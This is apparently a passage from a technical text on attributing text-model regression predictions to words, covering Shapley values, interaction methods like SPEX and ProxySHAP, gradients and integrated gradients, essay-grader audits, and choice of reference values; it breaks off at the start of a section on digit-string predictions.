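Sampling subsets in pairs, so that every word missing from one text is present in the other, improves the estimates with little extra computation. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved in *PolySHAP* that Kernel SHAP with paired sampling gives the same Shapley estimates as a fit that includes a term for every pair of words. This helps explain why paired sampling works so well in practice.

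### Grouping words into phrases and sentences

The pieces removed don't have to be single words, and larger pieces give fewer subsets. A 100-word review with six sentences has only 2⁶ = 64 subsets of sentences, few enough to compute exact Shapley values. Treating phrases as units also avoids many of the stranger fragments that removing single words produces.

Grouping words changes the scores. If "not great" is one piece in review B, it gets −10, and the score no longer shows the opposing effects of the two words. Grouping can also move credit between parts of the text. Suppose three critics each write "great" and their reviews form one input to the small model. Each "great" gets 6.7 points, so the first two critics together get 13.3. If the first two reviews are grouped into one piece and the third is another, each piece gets 10, so the first two critics' share falls from 13.3 to 10.

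Boyle and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose which pieces of text to score. In their example, a language model advises against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare for a customer who dislikes raw meat. Scoring whole sentences identified the two relevant ones. Splitting those into phrases such as "signature and only dish" raised the explanation's fidelity from 0.77 to 0.96. Fidelity measures how quickly the prediction changes when the highest-scoring pieces are removed, and how quickly it returns when they are put back. An automatic alternative, MExGen, scores large pieces such as paragraphs and then subdivides only the one with the highest score. This saves many model runs but can miss important words elsewhere.

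Narrowing the text first can be essential for long documents. One test measured how much the output of GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, changed when the top-ranked words were removed. On a collection of contracts, ordinary LIME scored 0. *Focus-LIME* (2026) applies LIME only to a small set of promising words, which raised the score to 0.481 when a cheaper model selected them. Without the cheaper model the score was 0.489, so using it barely reduced quality.

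### Finding interactions in long texts

Bitvai and Cohn's average set of reviews contains about 3.4 million pairs of words, not counting larger combinations. Methods that check every combination become impractical at around 20 inputs. Newer methods avoid the full search by assuming sparsity, meaning that only a few combinations matter and most of those involve few words.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this assumption to handle about 1,000 inputs. It expresses the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each possible set of words. A term changes sign whenever a word in its set is removed, and its coefficient measures how much the set matters. For the pair in review B, the coefficient is a quarter of the interaction, or −7.5.

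SPEX finds the large coefficients without testing each set of words separately. It removes words in patterns based on an error-correcting code, which is a way to recover a message from a noisy signal. Each group of runs yields a mixture of many coefficients. Since few coefficients are large, many mixtures contain only one large coefficient. Changing the pattern of removed words either flips that coefficient's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words are in its set, so the sequence of signs identifies the set.

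Kang and colleagues tested how well such a model, fitted with their method SPEX, predicts the network's output on randomly masked texts. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score words separately. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", those methods gave "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX identified the two as a pair. In another test, GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, wrongly answered a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a harmful interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

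SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for a 100-word input. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reached the same accuracy with about a tenth as many runs by also assuming that if a large combination matters, its smaller parts usually matter too. This held for more than 80% of the parts tested in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked texts, trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict its outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy.

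Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs on masked text about 15% to 25% better than a linear fit without interactions. Butler and colleagues used between 4,096 and 16,384 runs for a 256-word review, so the method still takes a lot of compute. With that many runs, the original SPEX was often no better than the linear fit. ProxySPEX's added assumption can also fail, such as when two words matter only as a pair and their separate effects cancel out on average.

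*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents ProxySHAP, the newest method in this line. It also trains decision trees, but extracts the interactions much faster and can correct them using the trees' remaining errors. On 54 datasets of text, images, tables and graphs, it was more accurate than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. The correction helps mainly with fewer than 30 inputs or a very large number of runs. Otherwise, it can add more noise than it removes, so it is usually better to omit it for a long review. Without the correction, the scores describe the trees' imitation of the network, including any mistakes in that imitation.

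Measuring interactions isn't always worth the extra computation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads a language model needs for arithmetic. A method without interactions did about as well with 300 runs as ProxySPEX did with 500, while searching more than ten times as many heads. ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its usual budget, but the result suggests that scores that ignore interactions may be enough to locate the important parts of a model or text, though explaining how "not" changes "great" still requires the interaction.

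### Which question the average answers

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) criticizes Shapley values for averaging the answers to many different questions. In review B, "not" lowers the rating by 30 points when "great" is present and has no effect on its own. The Shapley value averages these effects to −15, which matches neither case. People usually want one particular comparison. For example, a writer considering deleting "not" needs to know that the rating will rise by 30 points.

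An input can also have a positive score when increasing it would lower the output. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with the function 2 − (x − 1)², which is highest at x = 1. The input gets a score of +2 there, but increasing it further lowers the output. An essay grader that rewards length only up to a point would create the same problem.

Many of the texts in the average are also unnatural because they are missing half their words, so the unfamiliar-input objection is stronger here than for single removals. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that some subsets shouldn't count towards a word's score. Kumar and colleagues also describe an attack that exploits such inputs, in which a model discriminates illegally on real cases but behaves differently on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP creates, so that its explanations look fair.

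The axioms don't settle the matter, because critics disagree about which ones to keep. Kumar and colleagues object to linearity in particular, which they consider a mathematical convenience suited to little besides additive models. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) keep only linearity in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, and consider efficiency and the dummy rule too restrictive.

The best defence of the scores is that together they explain why the model gave this prediction and not the one it gives for an empty text. Kumar and colleagues accept this reading, though they doubt that people always care about the comparison. It may be enough for someone disputing a grade.

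Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, also defend Shapley values as the linear scores that best fit the model's predictions over all subsets. This is true only under Kernel SHAP's weights. Butler and colleagues report that on randomly masked texts, SHAP scores predicted the output worse than guessing its average. A review with ten copies of "great" shows how this can happen. With five copies removed, the small model still gives 70 points, but the Shapley values of the remaining five add up to only 60.

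In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) say that SHAP scores can mislead decision-makers. They attribute this to how v(S) is defined, not to Shapley's averaging, so they keep the averaging and propose a different v(S).

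## Following gradients from the number back to the words

Using gradients avoids the many model runs that removing words requires. After one run on the full text, the software works backwards through the network with the chain rule, as it does in training. This gives the slope of the prediction with respect to every input number at once.

The input numbers are the words' embeddings. If eᵢ is the embedding of word i, its gradient is

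gᵢ = ∂ŷ/∂eᵢ

The gradient gᵢ is a vector with one slope for each number in word i's embedding. A small change δ to the embedding changes the prediction by about gᵢ · δ, where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, adapted the idea from image recognition and displayed the absolute values of the slopes in a grid with one row per word.

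### Turning a vector into one score

Most readers want one number per word, and there are several ways to get it. Suppose a word has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (3, −4):

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | √(3² + 4²) | 5 |
| L1 norm | 3 + 4 | 7 |
| Mean | (3 − 4) / 2 | −0.5 |
| Dot product with the embedding | 3 × 2 − 4 × 1 | 2 |

This word looks harmful by the mean but helpful by the dot product. The two norms are never negative, so they measure how sensitive the prediction is to the word but not whether the word raises or lowers it.

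The dot product of the gradient and the word's embedding, usually called gradient times input, is the easiest to interpret in regression. It estimates how far the prediction would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant. This makes it a quick approximation of occlusion with zeros, and it has the same unit as the prediction, such as dollars or grade points. The gradient's norm is harder to interpret because it is in dollars per unit of distance between embeddings.

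### Saturation and integrated gradients

The slope often changes with the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, an effect called saturation. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so both the gradient and gradient times input give x no credit, although the output would be 0 if x were 0.

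Some regression models end in a function that saturates. Choi and colleagues' essay grader ends in a sigmoid, whose slope is 0.25 in the middle but only about 0.007 when its input is 5. Every word in an excellent essay would then have a tiny gradient. Taking the gradient of the sigmoid's input instead avoids this problem, but hidden units can saturate too.

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, averages the slope over a path. It starts from a baseline input e′, such as a text in which every embedding is zero, and moves in a straight line to the real input e:

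IGᵢ = (eᵢ − e′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(e′ + α(e − e′)) dα

Here gᵢ(…) is the word's gradient at a point on the path, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real text. For the function above, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which is the full change in the output.

In the small film-review model, each word has a single input that is 0 or 1, so gradient times input equals the gradient for every word that is present:

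| Review | Word | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients from the empty text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "great superb plot" | "great" | 20 | 20 |
| A | "superb" | 0 | 0 |
| A | Sum (true change: +20) | 20 | 20 |
| B: "not great" | "great" | −10 | +5 |
| B | "not" | −30 | −15 |
| B | Sum (true change: −10) | −40 | −10 |

In review B, both words rise together from zero to full strength along the path. The unit h2 is max(0, g + n − 1), which becomes max(0, 2α − 1), so it stays at zero until the words reach half strength. In the first half of the path, the slope is 20 for "great" and zero for "not". In the second half, it is −10 for "great" and −30 for "not". The averages are 5 and −15, which add up to the true change of −10.

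Integrated gradients always have this property, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They consider it especially desirable when people use the output as a number and not just to pick a label, such as when a model estimates insurance premiums. This makes the method a natural choice for regression.

The software replaces the integral with an average over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking that the scores add up to the correct total. With five equal steps in review B, three fall where h2 is on, so "great" gets 2 and "not" gets −18. The total is −16 instead of −10, so five steps are too few.

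#### A choice of path

Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same scores for review B but different scores for review A. In review A, Shapley values give "great" 12 and "superb" 8, because "superb" gets credit in the orders that add it first. Integrated gradients follow a single path that fades all the words in together, so "great" is always slightly ahead of "superb", and "superb" never determines the praise unit.

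Integrated gradients can give one word all the credit even when the other is almost as strong. If "superb" were worth 0.99 of "great" instead of 0.8, the words would still get 20 and 0, while their Shapley values would be 10.1 and 9.9. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case that uses the smaller of two numbers, and concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". Their main argument for the straight line is that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with the same role and the same values.

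The path also passes through inputs that don't correspond to any text, such as a word at half strength. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods that divide a prediction among its inputs. They treat the path and the baseline as assumptions that anyone publishing the resulting scores should report, and conclude that no method is free of such assumptions.

Gradients and integrated gradients also measure different things. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020), the paper on a widely used software library for these methods, separates scores that describe the effect of slight changes from scores that multiply by the distance to a baseline. The first kind measures sensitivity and the second measures share. The −10 for "great" in review B is correct as a sensitivity, because strengthening "great" there lowers the rating, and is wrong only as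 a share.

### A word that isn't there

None of these scores shows how adding a word to a review would change its rating. Adding "not" to review A would lower its rating from 70 to 40, yet standard software gives "not" a gradient of 0 there. The weighted input to unit h2 is exactly 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, the point where the ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020) notes that TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two best-known neural network packages, use 0 as the slope at that point. According to *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021), any value from 0 to 1 would be mathematically valid.

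The convention also affects words that are present. Programming h2 as z + max(0, −z), with z = g + n − 1, gives the same output for every input, but the software would then report a slope of 1 at the corner. In review A, the gradient for "not" would become −30 and the gradient for "great" would fall from 20 to −10.

Real networks rarely land exactly on a corner, and the toy model does so only because its inputs are whole numbers. But the gradient can miss the effect of adding a word even away from a corner. If the constant in h2 were −1.01 instead of −1, the slope for "not" would be zero under any convention, yet adding the word would still lower the prediction by 29.7 points. Integrated gradients also give zero for an absent word, because they multiply by the difference between its value in the text and its value in the empty baseline, which is zero. A transformer has no input for an absent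 word, so there is no gradient to take. Finding out what adding a word would do requires adding it and running the model.

### Which version finds the words that matter

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (*Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, 2021) tested the versions on classifiers whose most important words they knew. They inserted artificial tokens into some of the training texts and made them determine the label. The trained classifiers labeled nearly every such text correctly, while classifiers without this training were right half the time, so nothing else in the texts could have indicated the label. The researchers then measured how often each method ranked the artificial tokens at the top.

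The simplest method, the L2 norm of the gradient, worked best for BERT. It found at least 96% of the tokens in eight of nine tests and 87% in the ninth. The mean of the same gradient found only 34% to 46%, and gradient times input found 29% to 59%. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros did no better than gradient times input. A baseline of mask tokens raised their score to between 47% and 99%, and using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made almost no difference.

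For an older recurrent network, the methods ranked in nearly the reverse order. Gradient times input always found the token when a single token determined the label, but the L2 norm found only about half of the tokens when two determined it together. A result for one architecture is therefore weak evidence about another.

These tests also favour the norm because finding a suspicious token doesn't require a sign. In regression, the sign matters because someone explaining a price needs to know whether a word raised or lowered it.

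Gradients can also be largest in the wrong part of a text. Li and colleagues gave a simple recurrent network the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The gradients were large for the second clause and close to zero for the first. Yet the network correctly rated the sentence very negative, and it rated the second clause alone as positive. It must have used "I hate the movie", even though small changes to those words hardly affected its output.

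### Whisky ratings

Roemmele, in *Interpreting and Visualizing Neural Networks for Text Processing*, applied gradients to a regression model simple enough to work through by formula. The data were about 15,000 Reddit reviews of Scotch whisky, with ratings from 1 to 100 and an average of 84. Many reviewers write their rating in the text, so Roemmele replaced every digit with 0 to stop the model from copying it. The model's input is the number of times each word or common phrase occurs. One layer of sigmoid units and a linear head turn these counts into a predicted rating.

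Each word is a single number here, so its gradient is a single slope:

∂y/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) · wⱼ

Wᵢⱼ is the weight from word i to hidden unit j, hⱼ is the unit's activation, and wⱼ is its weight in the head. The middle factor, the slope of the sigmoid, is the only part that depends on the rest of the review.

To rank words in general, Roemmele computed the gradient for imaginary reviews of one word each. Some of the strongest were:

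| Lowers the rating | Score | Raises the rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "awful" | −0.446 | "000.0 proof" | 0.354 |
| "mixer" | −0.368 | "fantastic" | 0.317 |
| "urine" | −0.353 | "birthday" | 0.287 |
| "nail polish remover" | −0.332 | "nicely balanced" | 0.280 |
| "coke" | −0.302 | "unable" | 0.246 |

Some of these make sense only to whisky drinkers. High proof is apparently a good sign, and people mix cola with whisky they don't rate highly. The list also doesn't account for frequency. "Nail polish remover" appears in only 86 of the 11,832 training reviews, so it can strongly affect one rating but matter little to the model's predictions overall.

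The ranking changed when the words appeared in a real review. "Complex" scored strongly positive on its own but had little influence in a long, enthusiastic review that the model rated 94 and its writer rated 90. When Roemmele cut the review to its first few sentences, "complex" became important, and "shipping" and "cayenne" also gained influence. Roemmele attributes this to the full review having many other positive words, so each contributes only moderately, while the few left in the short version count for more.

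This can happen because the formula gives a unit a smaller slope as its activation approaches 1. The slope is 0.25 at an activation of 0.5, but only 0.0475, about a fifth as much, once praise has pushed the activation to 0.95. If "complex" works mainly through units that the other praise has saturated, it loses influence relative to words that work through different units. Its low score in the long review would then reflect that saturation, and wouldn't show that complexity has no effect on the model's predictions. Integrated gradients would probably have given the word a higher score, because their path includes points where the units aren't yet saturated.

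### Essays coloured by pretended grades

Alikaniotis and colleagues wanted to show students which words in an essay were good and which were bad. They used the gradient of the training error instead of the gradient of the grade. After running the network on an essay, they set the correct grade to the highest possible one and measured how strongly each word's embedding would have to change to reduce the error. They then did the same with the lowest possible grade. They reasoned that a good word needs little change to reach the top grade, and a bad word needs little to reach the bottom one. Each word's score was the first magnitude minus the second, and they displayed the scores on a scale from dark red for low quality to dark green for high.

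They reported that the model favoured correct punctuation and grammatical links between distant words, and could cope with mistakes such as "Being patience". It handled proper names badly and wrongly marked down "satisfied" in "which leaves the reader satisfied".

Their formulas don't support a division into good and bad words, however. This follows from the chain rule, though Alikaniotis and colleagues don't discuss it. The error for one essay is (ŷ − ỹ)², where ŷ is the predicted grade and ỹ the pretended one. Its gradient with respect to a word's embedding is

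2(ŷ − ỹ) · gᵢ

where gᵢ is the ordinary gradient of the grade. The magnitude is therefore 2|ŷ − ỹ| · ‖gᵢ‖, with ‖gᵢ‖ standing for the L2 norm. For a prediction between the lowest and highest grades, subtracting the two magnitudes gives

2(y_max − ŷ)‖gᵢ‖ − 2(ŷ − y_min)‖gᵢ‖ = 2(y_max + y_min − 2ŷ) · ‖gᵢ‖

The factor in front of ‖gᵢ‖ contains only the essay's grade and the ends of the scale, so it is the same for every word in the essay. The norm is never negative, so all nonzero word scores in an essay have the same sign.

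On a scale from 0 to 60, an essay with a predicted grade of 20 has a factor of 2(60 − 40) = 40, which makes every word look bad. At a predicted grade of 40 it is −40, so every word looks good, and at 30 every score is zero. Two words get the same score if one raises the grade as steeply as the other lowers it.

Within an essay, the words' scores differ only in the size of the gradient. If the software stretches the colours to cover each essay's own range of scores, red and green separate words with large gradients from words with small ones, and the colours swap when the predicted grade crosses the middle of the scale. The picture can still show where the grade is sensitive, but a student with a below-average essay could see the words that help most in red. Gradient times input would at least avoid this problem, because it gives each word its own sign.

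Alikaniotis and colleagues expected the method not to distinguish between correct and incorrect uses of the same word, because the error is available only at the end of the essay. They suggested scoring shorter passages separately.

### Auditing essay graders

Two later studies used integrated gradients to examine essay graders more systematically. In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism*, Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020) audited SkipFlow, a recurrent network designed to measure an essay's coherence, and MANN, which compares an essay with stored examples for each grade. In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) added a model built on BERT and tested all three on 100 essays for each of eight questions. The essays came from the same public competition as those used by Alikaniotis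 and colleagues.

SkipFlow's scores gave almost no credit to anything after the first 30% of an essay. MANN's scores covered the whole text but ranked "to", "of" and "are" above words about the topic. In the BERT model, most of the credit went to punctuation and to the special markers that separate pieces of text, so a student could learn nothing from those scores.

Both teams then changed the essays and ran the models again:

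| Result | SkipFlow | MANN | BERT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human graders (1 = perfect) | 0.764 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Share of words needed to keep the grade within one point | 31% | 51% | not reported |
| Average change in grade after shuffling sentences | 10% | 2% | 3% |
| Average change after replacing the highest- and lowest-scoring 10% of words with similar ones | 4.8% in 2020, 9.8% in 2021 | 2.4% | 3% |

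Parekh and colleagues call this "word-soup" scoring, because a few words determine most of the grade and their order hardly matters. Putting the words in random order changed the grade by only about 7% for SkipFlow and 1% for MANN. Nonsense essays from a text generator scored 22 and 18 out of 30 in one example. The models didn't reward obscure vocabulary, although critics of automatic grading had often claimed that such systems do. MANN gave negative scores to words such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity".

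The title's claim about a flat Earth has weaker support. When the researchers put a false statement at the start of an essay, about 70% of the statement's words ranked among the top fifth, compared with only 30% when they put it at the end. In the printed example, the false statement raised SkipFlow's grade from 24 to 25 and left MANN's at 18. This shows that the models didn't penalise the falsehood, but it is weak evidence that they rewarded it.

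#### How far to trust the audits

The findings about shuffling and deletion don't depend on integrated gradients being right, because the researchers ran the models on the changed essays. One comparison also supports the word scores, which evidently identified words the model could do without. Deleting the lowest-scoring 20% of words changed MANN's grades by less than 1%, while an earlier study that deleted a similar number at random lowered them by 20%.

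The percentages of words needed are hard to interpret if they average over all the questions, because one point is a third of the scale on the questions graded from 0 to 3 but a sixtieth on the one graded from 0 to 60. Integrated gradients add up to the essay's grade minus the grade the model gives the baseline. The researchers say that the word scores add up to the full grade because an empty essay should get zero. But on one question, removing every word lowered MANN's grades by an average of only 20% of the scale, which suggests that an empty essay got a grade well above zero. The word scores would not account for that part of the grade.

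Shuffling sentences reportedly changed the word scores by less than 0.002%, which is also hard to reconcile with a 10% change in SkipFlow's grades. If the word scores add up to the grade, they must change when it does. Increases and decreases may have cancelled out in the average, since Singla and colleagues say that about half of the changed grades went up.

#### Three words that change the grade

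Singla and colleagues also found the opposite weakness. They used gradients to search for short strings of words that would shift the grade of any essay. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised SkipFlow's grade for every essay on one question, by half the scale on average. Adding "grandkids auditory auditory" lowered 97% of the grades on another question, by 30% of the scale on average.

Such strings didn't always work that well. Adding three words raised the grade of between 41% and 100% of the essays, depending on which of the three models was used and which of the five questions with detailed results was being graded. The words were often rare in the training essays and occurred mostly with one grade, so the models had probably learned accidental associations.

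Integrated gradients gave these added words about three times the credit of ordinary words. Singla and colleagues trained a small network to detect tampered essays from that pattern, so nobody has to interpret the word scores. The network was 94.3% accurate, even when the added words were not in its training data.

### Essay graders since the audits

Some newer graders are sensitive to wording, unlike the older models. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested a language model that grades student answers against written criteria. Paraphrasing had little effect, but typing errors and added words made the grades less accurate, and replacing words with synonyms reduced accuracy the most. Some of the substitutes changed the meaning or broke the grammar, which a good grader should react to, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result.

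Small edits can still raise a text's score. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) counts a failure whenever one change to a text increases its score. Combining several kinds of training against such edits made models much more robust, while using only one kind often protected them only against particular attacks. Failures remained common when another language model chose the replacement words, though many of those replacements may have been reasonable improvements.

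Whether a word's influence is a fault also depends on what the grade should measure. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) notes that sophisticated writing is often relevant in a language test, but studies graders whose scores shouldn't depend on it.

Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, explain grades by properties of the whole essay instead of word scores. They trained transformers to grade about 12,700 school essays on each of three questions, with separate models for expression and for conventions such as grammar and punctuation. They then measured 61 properties of each essay, including sentence length and vocabulary, and trained an ensemble of decision trees to predict the transformer's grade from them. The trees accounted for 81% to 95% of the variation in the transformers' grades on essays not used to train the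 trees. Finally, they used Shapley values to find out which properties the trees' predictions depended on.

The models for expression and conventions shared 75% to 90% of their 20 most important properties. Properties that match the official grading criteria accounted for 90% to 95% of the total importance for expression, but only 12% to 18% for conventions. The 61 properties included only crude checks for grammatical errors, so the trees may have had to use other properties instead, but the low share could also mean that the models grade grammar by the wrong signs.

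## Deciding which number is explained and what it is compared with

Shapley values and integrated gradients always explain a difference. For review A in the small film-review model, they divide among its words the 20-point difference between its rating of 70 and the empty review's 50. But a reader who knows that films usually get about 60 would rather know why this one got 70 rather than 60, and that question can have a different answer. Language models that write their prediction as text give a probability to every number they could write, so someone has to decide which quantity to explain before computing any word scores.

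### Scores in dollars and points

A classifier's output rarely has a meaningful unit, so people mostly use its word scores as a ranking. Letzgus and colleagues argue that regression scores can be more informative because they can be in the same unit as the prediction. This requires the scores to add up to the prediction minus the reference value, which is why Letzgus and colleagues prefer Shapley values and integrated gradients to plain gradients. They doubt that multiplying other scores by a constant to reach the same total would show how much each input contributed.

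The network's output may need converting back to the original unit. Su and Lease train their models to predict (y − μ)/σ, where y is the true number, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the true numbers in the training data. Multiplying a word's score by σ converts it to the original unit, so if σ is 12 points, a score of 0.5 means 6 points.

Scores are harder to convert to dollars when the model predicts a logarithm. If a model predicts the natural logarithm of a film's revenue, a word with a score of 0.69 doubles the predicted revenue, and the number of dollars this adds depends on the rest of the review. To get scores in dollars, one has to convert the prediction to dollars before computing the scores.

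### Two bidders and a base price

Letzgus and colleagues use an auction to illustrate the choice of reference value. Two bidders offer 1,100 and 900, and the item sells for the higher bid. If the question is why the price is 1,100 and not 0, the bidders share the credit roughly equally, with Shapley values of 650 and 450, because either one alone would have brought in a large sum.

Now suppose the seller refuses to sell for less than 1,000 and asks where the extra 100 came from. All of it came from the first bidder, because the second wouldn't have bought the item even at the base price.

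A classifier that predicts whether the price exceeds 1,000 would not settle this, because many functions cross 1,000 at the same point but differ elsewhere. For example, if P is the price, P²/1,000 also equals 1,000 when P is 1,000, but it equals 1,210 when P is 1,100. An explanation of that function would attribute 210 to the first bidder instead of 100.

### Why subtracting the reference value changes nothing

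Subtracting 60 from the model's output to explain "why 70 and not 60?" has no effect on the scores from most methods. Removing "great" from review A lowers the rating from 70 to 66 and the shifted rating from 10 to 6, which is the same 4 points. Shapley values average such differences, so they remain 12 for "great" and 8 for "superb". They still add up to 20, although the rating is only 10 points above the reference. Gradients don't change either, because a constant has a slope of zero.

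One solution is to replace the empty review with a baseline input that the model rates at 60. Usually many inputs get this rating, and the choice of baseline can change the words' scores. In the small model, "great" at half strength gets 60, and so does "superb" at 62.5% strength. Integrated gradients assigns all 10 points to "great" with the first baseline, but 5.7 to "great" and 4.3 to "superb" with the second. Letzgus and colleagues suggest averaging over several baselines, which makes the result less arbitrary but takes more computation.

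Another solution is clipping, which replaces the rating y with max(0, y − 60). The empty review gets 0, "great" alone gets 10, "superb" alone gets 6, and both together get 10. "Great" adds 10 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 7. "Superb" adds 6 or 0, so its value is 3.

| Reference value | "great" | "superb" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
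| 60 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 66 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Halving the original scores would have given 6 and 4, which also add up to 10. The true split is more uneven because "superb" by itself can raise the rating only to 66. The higher the reference value, the less of the remaining difference "superb" can account for.

Clipping introduces its own distortion by hiding whatever happens below the reference value. It also works only if the reference value lies between the prediction for the baseline and the prediction for the actual review. For example, clipping can't fully explain why Review B got a rating of 40 instead of 60. The baseline, an empty review, gets only 50, so the words in Review B account for only 10 of the 20 missing points. Explaining the full difference requires a baseline text with a rating of 60.

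A reward model's scores have no fixed zero, so a round number is a poor reference value. The natural choice is the score of another reply to the same prompt.

### Changing the network to fit the question

Some methods don't use a baseline input. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides the prediction among the units of the last hidden layer, then divides each unit's share among the units in the layer below, and continues down to the input. Subtracting a reference value from the prediction changes only the constant in the linear head, and LRP normally leaves that constant unexplained. Letzgus and colleagues propose two ways to make the explanation account for the reference value.

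In retraining, they train a copy of the network to predict the shifted output within a chosen range of values. They suggest keeping the constant in the last layer fixed, because training could otherwise change only that constant. However, the copy may reach the same numbers for different reasons. It may also lose a fault that the original has, which an audit of the copy would then miss.

Restructuring rewrites the last layers without training. It subtracts part of each activation in the last hidden layer, choosing the parts so that together they account for the reference value:

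y − ỹ = b + Σⱼ wⱼ(aⱼ − ãⱼ), with ãⱼ = max(0, aⱼ − t)

Here ỹ is the reference value, aⱼ is the activation of unit j, and ãⱼ is the part to subtract. Subtracting ãⱼ caps each activation at t, so the largest activations shrink the most. Letzgus and colleagues call this flooding.

In the auction, a network can compute the higher bid as half the sum of the bids plus half the difference between them. The sum unit has an activation of 2,000 and the difference unit 200, so they contribute 1,000 and 100 to the price. With a reference value of 1,000, t is 100, so both units keep an activation of 100 and contribute 50 each. The difference between the bids now accounts for half of the amount to explain, up from about a tenth of the original output.

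Both methods were tested on five small datasets with 4 to 13 inputs. Compared with simply rescaling the original scores, restructuring reduced the error by 22% and retraining reduced it by 17%. The tests treated Shapley values of the clipped prediction as correct, so they measured agreement with clipping and not whether clipping is right. Restructuring also requires a ReLU layer just before the linear head, and transformer-based reward models usually don't have that layer.

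The reference value can change which parts of the input an explanation highlights. In one example, a network estimated people's age from photographs. For a 96-year-old, the whole face contributed to the difference from a reference value of 10 years. When the reference value was 80, the contributions came mainly from the area around the eyes.

#### Splitting the prediction into ranges

A user may not know in advance which reference value matters. Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024), in *XpertAI*, therefore split the prediction into ranges that add up to the whole and explain each range separately. Review A's 20 points could form two ranges:

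| Range | "great" | "superb" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 | 5 | 5 |
| 60 to 70 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 8 |

Either word alone can raise the rating to 60, so the two share the credit for the lower range equally. Because Shapley values are linear, adding the scores for individual ranges gives the scores for any reference value that lies on a range boundary. Methods based on removal or gradients need no retraining for this, but LRP still requires a trained substitute for the last layer.

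The method was applied to a network that predicts ratings of Spanish red wine from data such as price, winery and region. Price was by far the most important input in the ordinary explanation of why excellent wines scored highly. It also dominated when excellent wines were compared with poor ones, but it hardly mattered when they were compared with good ones.

In another network for estimating age, an explanation relative to a reference value of 77 years showed that the mouth lowered the predictions for old people. The ordinary explanation did not show this effect. To check it, the researchers covered each mouth with one from an average, and therefore younger, face. The predicted age rose in many cases, as the explanation relative to 77 years implied it should.

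Across five datasets, the method made integrated gradients 1.9% to 10.6% better at identifying the inputs that matter within a range, and LRP 2.5% to 50.7% better. None of the datasets was text, but the calculation should also work for text because it uses only the model's output.

### When the prediction is a string of digits

When a model has a linear head, the number to explain is obviously the head's output. The choice is less obvious for a language model that writes its prediction, because the model produces a probability for every possible string of digits and software then turns those probabilities into one number.

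In *Decoding-based Regression*, Song and Bahri (2025) studied this approach in isolation. They took ordinary networks that predict a number from a table of data and replaced the last layer with a small transformer that writes the number digit by digit. The first digit selects one of ten intervals, the second selects a tenth of that interval, and so on. The probability of the full number is the product of the probabilities of its digits. Although the training treated digits as unrelated symbols, the new layer predicted better than a standard one on most of their real-world tasks.

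Later work has extended the idea. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) predicts measurements of computer programs from their text. Its model writes the sign, exponent and leading digits separately, so 72.5 becomes 725 × 10⁻¹. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) made training account for numerical distance by letting the model write the whole number and then rewarding it for a small error. This method beat both the earlier training methods and standard heads on tables and code.

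Written numbers have done less well on ordinary text. In Su and Lease's tests, averaging over possible answers did worse than their own head, and fine-tuned models that wrote a single answer did worse still. The single answers had a 57% correlation with the true values, compared with 66% for the best averaging method.

#### What to explain

Suppose a model rates a review from 0 to 9, and removing one word changes its probabilities like this:

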